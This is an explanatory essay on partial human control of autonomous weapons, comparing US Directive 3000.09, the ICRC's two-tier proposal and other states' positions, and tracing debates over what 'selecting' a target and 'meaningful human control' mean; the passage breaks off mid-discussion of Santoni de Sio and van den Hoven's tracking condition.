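# Partial human control of autonomous weapons: what compromise policies require and why they often fail

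## What lies between full human control and full autonomy?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Landmines roughly fit this definition, and since 1980 warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Militaries have so far used such guns and similar systems mainly against missiles, aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects that to change because machine learning lets engineers build weapons that recognise more kinds of target in more crowded surroundings. Since 2014 governments have discussed how to respond to autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose member states decide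 by consensus.

Policies on autonomous weapons range from requiring a person to control every use of force to letting militaries field weapons that find and attack targets alone. Many compromise policies, also called hybrid positions, fall between these extremes. They allow some autonomy in attacking targets but keep a defined human role. They differ in what the person does, when, and with how much information.

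### The steps of an attack

An attack has several steps, and a machine can take over one of them while people keep the rest, so asking whether a weapon "is autonomous" tends to be unproductive. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) complained that the CCW talks had got stuck on this question and urged diplomats to discuss autonomy function by function. NATO doctrine for urgent targets has seven steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess), but six plainer ones are enough for most purposes.

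- Find: a sensor picks up an object. Project Maven, a United States military programme, does this with software that scans drone video and satellite images.
- Identify: someone or something works out what the object is. Recognition software compares sensor readings with stored signatures, typically shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine.
- Select: out of several candidates, one becomes the target. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence calculates where a rocket will land and may suggest ignoring one that threatens nothing.
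- Decide: a person or a program commits to using force. Legal checks should be complete by this point, or at least that is the traditional picture.
- Strike: the weapon travels to the target and hits it. Homing missiles have steered themselves for decades, and hardly anyone objects to that.
- Assess: someone or something checks whether the attack worked and whether to fire again.

A rule that "a human must select the target" can mean quite different things depending on which part of selection its drafters had in mind. In a planned NATO attack, as Sari describes it, staff gather candidate targets, check the intelligence, review whether each is lawful to attack, rank them and approve some. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. The pool of candidates shrinks at every stage, so there is no single moment of choice to reserve for a human.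 A commander who orders a weapon to hunt for enemy radars has already done part of the selecting, and the weapon does the rest when it picks a particular radar.

In 2017, SIPRI counted 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 50 advised an operator who decided whether to fire, and 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Most of the 49 were defences against incoming projectiles. Another 24 were essentially surveillance systems, and the researchers could not tell whether the remaining 31 could fire on their own. The count predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine, so it is better read as history than as a description of current weapons.

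### Approval, supervision and preset limits

Compromise policies draw on three forms of partial control.

Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", the weapon attacks only after a person has authorised that target. The United States military's "semi-autonomous" category is slightly looser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, it covers weapons that attack individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, including fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody guides after launch. Approval in this sense means that a person picked the target, but a vehicle can still drive off or a bystander can walk up between the approval and the impact.

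Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the weapon attacks on its own unless a person watching it intervenes. If that person is distracted, confused or too slow, the attack goes ahead, whereas under a rule requiring human approval it would not.

Preset limits are bounds that people set before launch on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, explained in 2019 that these limits matter because the user of an autonomous weapon picks a "what" rather than the "where and when" picked for an artillery shell. The weapon then applies force wherever and whenever its sensors detect a match. The "what" is a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. An anti-vehicle mine may have a profile as simple as a pressure above 150 kilograms. Profiles always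 catch some things the user never meant to hit. If a weapon homes on engine heat and the commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles, every civilian car in the area also fits the profile. The commander can narrow the profile, or can limit the weapon to an area and a period in which no civilian cars will appear. Limits on area and duration matter most where the profile is crude.

Real weapons combine these forms. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Many of these weapons are also fixed in place, and most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Mines are the major exception, and the harm they did led states to write separate treaties for them. Militaries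 therefore already keep to a middle position out of habit. The political questions are whether to make that habit a rule before it erodes, and whether the human supervision involved amounts to "meaningful human control", a popular phrase whose meaning is still disputed.

### Four example systems

The Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles in the last seconds before impact. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls within a set range. If all three are true, the gun can fire by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.

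The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its users define the area before launch. The Harpy then searches that area for radar emissions and attacks a radar it finds, without anyone approving that particular target.

In the war in Ukraine, a pilot flies the link-loss drone by video and picks a target. Onboard software then locks onto the target and steers the final stretch, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such attack, which became public because Russian forces had intercepted the drone's video feed.

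Habsora, or "the Gospel", is Israeli software that proposes targets for people to approve but does not fire weapons itself. It reportedly cross-references phone data, images and locations, for example to check whether a flagged phone number is at a particular address.

Only the Phalanx and the Harpy are autonomous weapon systems in the strict sense. The ICRC excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target already defined, such as the link-loss drone, and treats target-proposing software, such as Habsora, as a separate subject. Both still belong in a discussion of compromise policies because the human decision they keep may have little substance. The person may add little to Habsora's suggestion, and the drone may differ little from a fully autonomous weapon.

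How little control a human might have over an attack became a practical question in 2026. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, found that pilots still steered drones by hand up to the target, while neural networks handled recognition and the last part of the flight. In August, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported an attack in which, according to its headline, no person had picked the target. Ukrainian investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer from the wreckage, with readable code for recognising objects. This does not by itself prove that the drone chose its own target, because a drone that locks on to a target chosen by a pilot would carry similar parts. The difference is whether a person marked the target first, which the wreckage may not show.

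### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or launches an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

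The ICRC illustrates these duties with an example in which soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks and their enemy sends a weapon to destroy trucks of that shape. A truck carrying troops to the front is a lawful target, but only while the troops are using it. Distinction rules out attacking an identical truck full of fleeing civilians, but the two may look the same to the sensor. If a troop truck stops beside a crowded clinic, whether a strike is proportionate depends on how many people are nearby and how much the truck matters at that moment. The duty to take precautions requires somebody to look, and to call off the strike if the situation has changed. Most of this difficulty would disappear if the weapon were targeting military radars at sea, because a military radar stays a military object from one hour to the next and few civilians live around it.

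Lawyers disagree about when a strike's lawfulness must be checked. In the ICRC's view, commanders must judge, when they switch the weapon on, that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That is possible only under tight limits. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can complete it before the weapon has found one. If Sari is right, preset limits are not enough to meet this duty. Some of the checking must take place after launch, so either a person must stay involved or a machine must do part of it.

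### Why states look for a middle position

Speed is the oldest reason to let a machine fire without human approval. The Rapier, a British air defence system, takes about six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells have even less time. Requiring a person to approve each shot would in practice abolish these defences, which no major military will accept.

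Jamming is the newer reason, because a remotely piloted drone needs a radio link and fails if an enemy cuts it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington research institute's study of events to the end of 2024, estimates that ordinary piloted drones succeed roughly 10 to 20 percent of the time, and drones that navigate the last stretch themselves 70 to 80 percent. These figures call for some caution because the study relies heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, but it is hard to doubt that the self-navigating drones succeed more often. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Russian jamming had failed by mid-2026 to keep pace with drones that no longer need a link (RSIS, 2026).

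Autonomy also helps a smaller army fight a larger one, as Ukraine is doing, because a weapon that needs a skilled pilot from launch to impact ties up one person per attack. CSIS found that one or two self-guiding drones could often do what had taken eight or nine aircraft, and that soldiers could learn to use them in half an hour to a day. Rivalry also pushes countries toward autonomy. American defence officials have said that the United States may have to build fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

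Critics sometimes overlook the humanitarian argument for autonomy. The United States government argued in 2018 that automated targeting can strike military objects more accurately and with less harm to bystanders. Software also does not panic or take revenge. However, an older Congressional Research Service report, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that every copy of a piece of software shares the same faults. Unlike a tired soldier's single mistake, a flaw in a target profile can repeat across a whole fleet before anyone notices.

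Lawful judgment is the first consideration on the other side. The recognition software that SIPRI surveyed could apply the principle of distinction only by ignoring whatever didn't match its target profile. It could not recognize surrender, with the one known exception of a South Korean sentry gun that could detect raised arms. Software has improved a great deal since 2017, but a better classifier still has to infer intention from posture, and the ICRC points out that the same movement can mean surrender or attack depending on context.

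Responsibility is a separate worry. Legal duties under IHL fall on people, and a commander is expected to answer for an attack. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know whom or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. That person can still answer for the decision to use the weapon, but it is much less clear whether this is enough when the weapon hits the wrong target.

According to the argument from dignity, there is something wrong with a machine process determining who dies, even if the process is accurate. The ICRC's 2018 report *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* found this concern, along with those about human agency and moral responsibility, most acute when the weapon targets people directly.

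A compromise looks attainable because the reasons for autonomy and the reasons for human control are not always strongest for the same weapons. Speed matters most for weapons like the Phalanx, which targets missiles, and concerns about judgment and dignity are weakest there. Letting ships defend themselves therefore requires almost no one to give anything up. But jamming and numbers favour autonomy along a land front, against soldiers and vehicles and often with civilians in the area, where the reasons for human control are strongest. A policy that works well for the Phalanx may therefore be useless for drones.

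### Three ways a compromise can fail

People who say that such compromises fail may have any of three things in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

A compromise may never be adopted, because the CCW works by consensus and a single state can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. Negotiating records provide evidence of this political failure, but they cannot show that the proposed control would have been a bad one.

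States may also adopt a compromise whose wording constrains nothing. An often-cited example is the standard in United States policy, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level, and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. Almost any weapon could meet such a flexible standard. The policy as a whole may still constrain weapons, because it also requires realistic testing and a review by senior officials, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Vague wording also makes agreement easier, so negotiators desperate to avoid deadlock have a reason to write a text that constrains nothing.

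Finally, a military may adopt a clear rule, follow it, and still not get the control it wanted. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, who were under stress and already believed they faced an attack, mistook it for a warplane descending towards them. A rule requiring human approval of every target would not have changed the outcome, because people made the decision to fire.

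## What do the main compromise policies require?

The main compromise policies differ in which weapons they cover, what a person must decide, when they must decide it, and whether anyone can still stop the attack afterwards. Statements of principle are a poor guide to these differences, because in 2019 every member state of the CCW endorsed the idea that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and governments with very different policies all cite it.

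### The United States

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive is an internal instruction to the American military, not a law. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to many news reports, it does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

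Under the directive, a weapon's category depends on who selects the target and not on how advanced the software is.

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but it may find, track and identify candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself.
- An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once activated.
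- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

The semi-autonomous category includes even missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. A weapon's classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it. The same missile would arguably no longer qualify if a crew fired it into an area full of vehicles similar to the target.

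The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" applies to weapons in all three categories. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires humans to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require anyone to see the target, so a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area, with due care and under the rules of engagement, could meet it.

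Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. Its controls must show which tasks the machine is performing and how to switch functions on and off. A weapon that left its search area and kept attacking would breach these rules under any reading of "appropriate".

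The category also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones by striking objects rather than people. The Phalanx easily qualifies for this exemption. An autonomous weapon that targeted soldiers would not, but the directive would still permit it if the officials approved. Mines and cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether.

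Some weapons are capable of more autonomy than their users allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as a weapon under human supervision, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each attack. The directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and operator-controlled modes as autonomous, but the classification depends on how the military intends the weapon to function. A drone with an autonomous mode could therefore avoid senior review if nobody planned to use that mode. Commanders who later wanted to use it would need new approval.

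The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a supervisor could do without approving any target. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement that it had not.

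### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. The ICRC (2026) stressed in an advocacy paper that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for two bans on autonomous weapons. The first would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that changed its own targeting rules after launch would clearly qualify, but so could a simple weapon with a crude target profile if its users left it running for weeks in a place with changing traffic. The second ban would cover weapons that target people. Any other autonomous weapon would have to operate away from civilians, within limits on its targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and under a supervisor who could switch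 it off in time.

The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. Other objects, such as a truck carrying troops, can become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, but an autonomous weapon could never attack them. This would be a significant restriction for armies, because many forces travel in commandeered civilian vehicles. But it would also mean that software doesn't have to determine what a vehicle is being used for, which is where it is most likely to make mistakes.

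In August 2026 the ICRC responded to a draft report by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss autonomous weapons. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft as a record of where states had converged. Its summary of the paper (ICRC, 2026) recommended adding a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Both ideas had been central to the ICRC's proposal for five years, so the draft fell well short of what it wanted. It still urged states to adopt the draft and begin negotiating a treaty in 2027. On 18 November it was still calling on states to act in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

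The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the clearest difference between its proposal and American policy. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous gun that fires at soldiers needs a senior review. The ICRC's proposal would make it illegal, even if an attentive person supervised it. The ban would not apply if a person had to approve each human target, because the gun would no longer be autonomous. The proposal therefore amounts to requiring human approval for attacks on people, while relying on supervision and preset limits for attacks on military equipment.

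### Positions of other governments

A 2022 British defence policy ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but set no fixed rule for what kind of involvement each context requires. In 2023 Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons to the GGE. Britain's approach is close to the American one, and its term "context-appropriate" has roughly the same function as "appropriate" in the American policy.

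France and Germany favour a two-tier approach that would ban a much smaller class of weapons than the ICRC's. In a 2022 joint paper with five other European states, they proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other autonomous weapons by requiring commanders to set limits on the task, the targets, the area and the time. In 2021, France's defence ethics committee had described the class to be banned as fully autonomous lethal weapons that could change their own operating rules, including their rules for attacking targets, without any assessment of the situation by military command. It is hard to think of a reason why an army would want such weapons, so states would lose little by giving them up. Germany has also worked with governments that want stricter rules. Sari lists it among the signatories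 of a joint commentary with Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others.

China uses the language of prohibition for a class of weapons that may not exist. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five, and no known weapon does. Indiscriminate weapons are also already illegal. The paper set a stricter standard for "acceptable" weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. Many weapons would fit neither description, and China left their status open.

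Russia opposes new binding rules and regards existing IHL as sufficient. In papers for the GGE it has accepted that humans should control autonomous weapons, but argued that each state should choose its own forms of control. The forms it lists include limits on targets, area and duration, as well as the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon. These are similar to the ICRC's, but Russia objects to making them internationally binding. Its stated position does not rule out weapons such as the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025.

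The broadest text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023. A year later, the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states, including Britain, France and Germany but not China or Russia. The declaration is not binding. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, for training against over-reliance on software, and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It contains no rule about who selects a target.

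The British, French, German, Chinese and Russian positions described here date from 2018 to 2023, and details may have changed during the GGE's 2026 sessions.

| Policy | Systems covered | What a person must decide | When | Power to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but not mines or cyber weapons | The target or specific group if semi-autonomous; how, when, where and why to use the weapon if autonomous | Before the attack, or before activation | Required only for supervised weapons; others must break off or ask if they cannot keep within limits |
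| ICRC proposal | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | Whether to use the weapon against military equipment, within tight limits; never against people | Before activation and while it runs | Required |
| Britain | Weapons that identify, select and attack | Depends on context | Depends on context | Depends on context |
| France and Germany | Ban on weapons wholly outside human control; rules for other lethal autonomous weapons | Task, targets, area and time | Mainly before use | Enough control to keep the weapon within its task |
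| China | Five-feature "unacceptable" class; a separate "acceptable" class | No specific decision | Throughout the task | Required for "acceptable" weapons |
| Russia | No new binding category | Each state chooses | Each state chooses | One option among several |
| Political Declaration | Military AI in general | Senior oversight; nothing on individual targets | Mainly before deployment | Ability to deactivate a misbehaving system |

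### What counts as selecting a target?

Most definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself. Nearly everyone takes "engage" to mean "attack", but "select" has no agreed meaning. A commander who sends a weapon to hunt for enemy radars has done part of the selecting if the word includes choosing the type of target. If it means only choosing a particular radar, the weapon does all of it.

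Governments disagree about whether the Phalanx gun selects its targets. In 2015 the ICRC defined selecting a target to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and Switzerland adopted that definition. By this standard the Phalanx selects its targets. Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx only detects targets, using parameters its controller has set, and does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. Under the British reading, a weapon could find and destroy things without selecting any of them.

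The American directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, and excludes general classes of target and specific types, such as one model of tank. A commander who orders an attack on a column that scouts have located has therefore selected the targets, but one who orders an attack on any tank of a certain model has not, and a weapon that carries out the second order is autonomous. This definition closes the largest loophole, because a commander could otherwise "select" every tank in the enemy's army with one sentence.

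The directive also leaves a smaller loophole, because it does not set a time or distance beyond which a group of targets stops counting as a group. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the operator's selection of the formation still allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one. Drones that recognise tanks by their appearance probably cannot tell those tanks from others of the same model, so in practice they would be attacking a type of target within an area, which the directive excludes from the semi-autonomous category.

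The GGE's draft of June 2026 makes a similar distinction in less detail. According to Sari, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", but not if they determined "the specific target or group of targets". An earlier version, from March, mentioned only "the specific target(s)". Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can now depend on the difference between a set and a group. Without a definition of "group" as narrow as the American one, a government might describe all the radars of an enemy air defence command as a group and argue that the treaty does not cover a weapon that hunts for them.

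Governments have also argued over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" targets as well as select them. This was among the week's most debated issues at the September 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The choice between "and" and "or" also affects which weapons the definition covers. If a weapon must identify, select *and* engage targets by itself, the definition might exclude one whose suggestions a person approves without scrutiny. If autonomy in any one function is enough, the definition may include homing missiles that armies have used lawfully for decades. The draft articles that Britain, the United States and others proposed in 2023 used "and" in the preamble and "or" in one article.

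Sari would drop the list of functions, read "select" broadly enough to include identification, and ask which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. This is a better question, but negotiators would still have to decide how much people can leave to the machine before stricter rules apply.

### One munition, three missions

The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, shows how much depends on these definitions. An air force could use the same hardware to attack enemy air defences in at least three ways. It could locate a single radar and send the munition to home in on it. It could locate a battery with four radars and let the munition attack whichever one was transmitting. Or it could do what the Harpy's makers had in mind, and let the munition search an area for any signal that matches its library of hostile radars.

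| Policy | One located radar | One located battery of four radars | Any listed radar in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous, because the battery is a specific target group | Autonomous; needs senior review |
| GGE draft, June 2026 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, if a battery is a "group of targets" | Autonomous |
| ICRC proposal | Not autonomous | Unclear, because the munition picks the individual radar | Autonomous; allowed only within limits |
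| Britain's 2018 reading | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably not autonomous, because it detects targets by set parameters |

These classifications follow from the wording of the policies and are not official rulings. Just Security likewise describes the Harpy as only "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. Sari notes that the boundary is gradual even for ordinary anti-radar missiles. A missile fired at one known radar only refines its point of impact, but it comes to resemble a Harpy if the crew widens the search to include any radar of the right class.

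The other policies would treat the three missions in much the same way. The munition follows fixed rules from a human command, so it falls outside the class that France and Germany want to ban. It does not kill indiscriminately or learn, so it is not "unacceptable" to China, although a version that nobody could recall would not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon either. Russia would let the state that owns the munition decide.

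None of these policies bans the munition outright, although the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons might apply if users let the munition roam too widely for too long. How the munition is classified changes what its user must do, more under some policies than others. If the Pentagon reclassifies an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous, the weapon no longer needs senior review but must still meet the human judgment standard, pass realistic tests and keep within its limits of time and area. If a government could do the same under a treaty based on the GGE draft, the treaty would no longer cover the weapon, and only the general law of armed conflict would apply. A loose definition of "select" would therefore weaken the treaty more than the American directive.

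The damage might still be small for radars, since few civilians live beside them, but it would be larger for a drone that recognises people. A commander might send such drones against "the infantry company in that village". If naming the company counts as selecting the targets, the drones are not autonomous, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not apply to them, even though they would still have to tell soldiers from villagers without help.

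### Is flexibility a virtue?

In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that the right level of human judgment can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even different functions of one weapon. This is true, since a rule that suits the Phalanx may not suit a drone over a town.

There is also a good case for letting people select groups of targets. The staff who approve an attack on a radar battery have intelligence reports, legal advice and perhaps several hours. An operator who must choose between four signals in the last few seconds has none of these and may only add delay. Countries with large stocks of homing missiles would also find a treaty easier to accept if its definition left out weapons sent against known groups. At the first GGE session of 2026, some delegations objected to a draft because it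 might cover such missiles.

But on Sari's reading, the duty to verify concerns what the weapon actually finds, while even careful early decisions concern what the staff expect it to find. The staff may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. International judges reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander during the siege of Sarajevo. The appeals chamber refused to treat attacks as lawful simply because of the character of the zones they hit, and insisted on distinguishing civilians from combatants case by case. Those proceedings did not involve autonomous weapons, but if the law does not let a commander rely on a category when soldiers do the searching, it is hard to see why it should when a machine does.

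Flexible categories also give the most discretion to people with a reason to use it. A programme office that wants to avoid a senior review has an incentive to claim that its plans involve a "specific target group". Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The uncertainty also affects companies that want limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The scope of any restriction on that use depends on which weapons count as "fully autonomous".

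Flexibility is much easier to justify for "appropriate" than for "select". Officials who have to decide how much judgment a weapon requires must consider the weapon, but they may never reach that question if they can decide that a human has already selected the targets. A better rule would leave the level of judgment open but define a group of targets tightly, for example by limiting how long ago someone last located the group and how far it may have spread.

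The American directive already contains part of such a rule. It requires a weapon to stop or request further input if it cannot complete an attack as its operator intended. On a strict reading, the drones that find the tanks scattered should request instructions, or abandon the attack if jamming has cut their radio link. But armies want autonomous drones largely so that jamming will not stop an attack, so they will be most tempted to read the rule loosely when the link is cut.

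## Why is meaningful human control hard to define?

Words such as "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" let each government decide how much human involvement an attack needs. "Meaningful human control" is almost as open to interpretation, although it became popular because it seemed to set a firmer standard. The main attempts to define it conflict over weapons already in service.

### Where the phrase came from

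In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that this promise meant little, because the Ministry of Defence's doctrine accepted that an attack could be legal even if no person had assessed the target. The doctrine described a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors. The minister and the doctrine did not strictly contradict each other, since somebody always programs a weapon and sets its mission. A promise of "human control" therefore rules out almost nothing, so the campaigners added "meaningful" to exclude control that consists only of programming a weapon and setting its mission.

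They wanted people to have such control over every "individual attack", and listed three requirements.

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the attack.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

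An individual attack could include several target objects, but the group Article 36 did not say how many or over how large an area. It knew that ship-mounted anti-missile guns already fired at whatever matched certain indicators. It criticised the British doctrine for giving no guidance on how tightly to limit such weapons, but it did not provide that guidance itself.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, had told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". By May 2014 it was a major theme of the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), called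 the idea "intuitively appealing" even though nobody had defined it precisely.

Governments could also support the phrase without agreeing on a policy. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) imagined three states that all endorse it. One thinks a person must approve everything the weapon does, another would accept an operator with a veto, and the third believes programming the weapon is enough control.

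Hardly anyone would say that a person has meaningful control over a weapon if they sit in a room and fire it by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. Most real weapons fall between this extreme case and a soldier with a sword. To classify them, a definition has to specify whether people must control the weapon or only its effects, how long their control must last, and whether it belongs to one operator or to a whole institution.

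### The weapon or its effects

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a strict definition of meaningful human control. Commanders would need complete, up-to-date knowledge of the place under attack and would have to notice and respond to any changes there. Someone would have to think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and what else might be harmed. There would also have to be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. The definition mostly requires control over the weapon itself, because a person must be able to follow what it is doing and stop it.

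Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected to definitions that require full knowledge of the target area and the ability to call a weapon back, because war has almost never worked that way. Soldiers have lacked such knowledge since at least the catapult, and they can't call back a thrown rock. If most weapons in history fail a definition, it doesn't help much in identifying what is new about autonomous ones.

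The two researchers, then at a Washington think tank, started instead from weapons that people already accept. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the staff who chose it. At least 30 countries have defences that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a crew merely supervises. From such cases Horowitz and Scharre extracted three components of meaningful human control:

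1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

People can have meaningful control over a weapon without watching the target or being able to recall the weapon. An artillery crew cannot steer a shell in flight, but can control its effects by knowing where it will land and who is there.

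This standard is more realistic, but it has two weaknesses. Crootof predicted that states would argue about "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful". Also, a definition built from accepted practice will count that practice as meaningful control, so it may offer little help with a weapon that has no close precedent.

Horowitz and Scharre also left open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way to make sure people follow existing law. If it is only the latter, a weapon that people can use lawfully already has enough human control, and the phrase adds nothing to the rules. Those who want a new requirement have to explain what existing law leaves out. They usually point to accountability, the view that people should make moral judgments about killing, and the danger of a weapon that is lawful when it works but disastrous when it malfunctions.

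In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a more exact account of what it means to control effects. They drew on a theory of free will on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger, but that reason has no effect on what they do. The two philosophers applied this theory to people and machines working together, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

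The first condition is tracking. A decision-making system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect. This involves more than getting the right result in the case at hand. Suppose that a commander does not want to attack if children are present. The system tracks that reason only if both of these statements are true:

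- If children were at the target, the system would register them and hold back.
- If no children were there, it would not register any.

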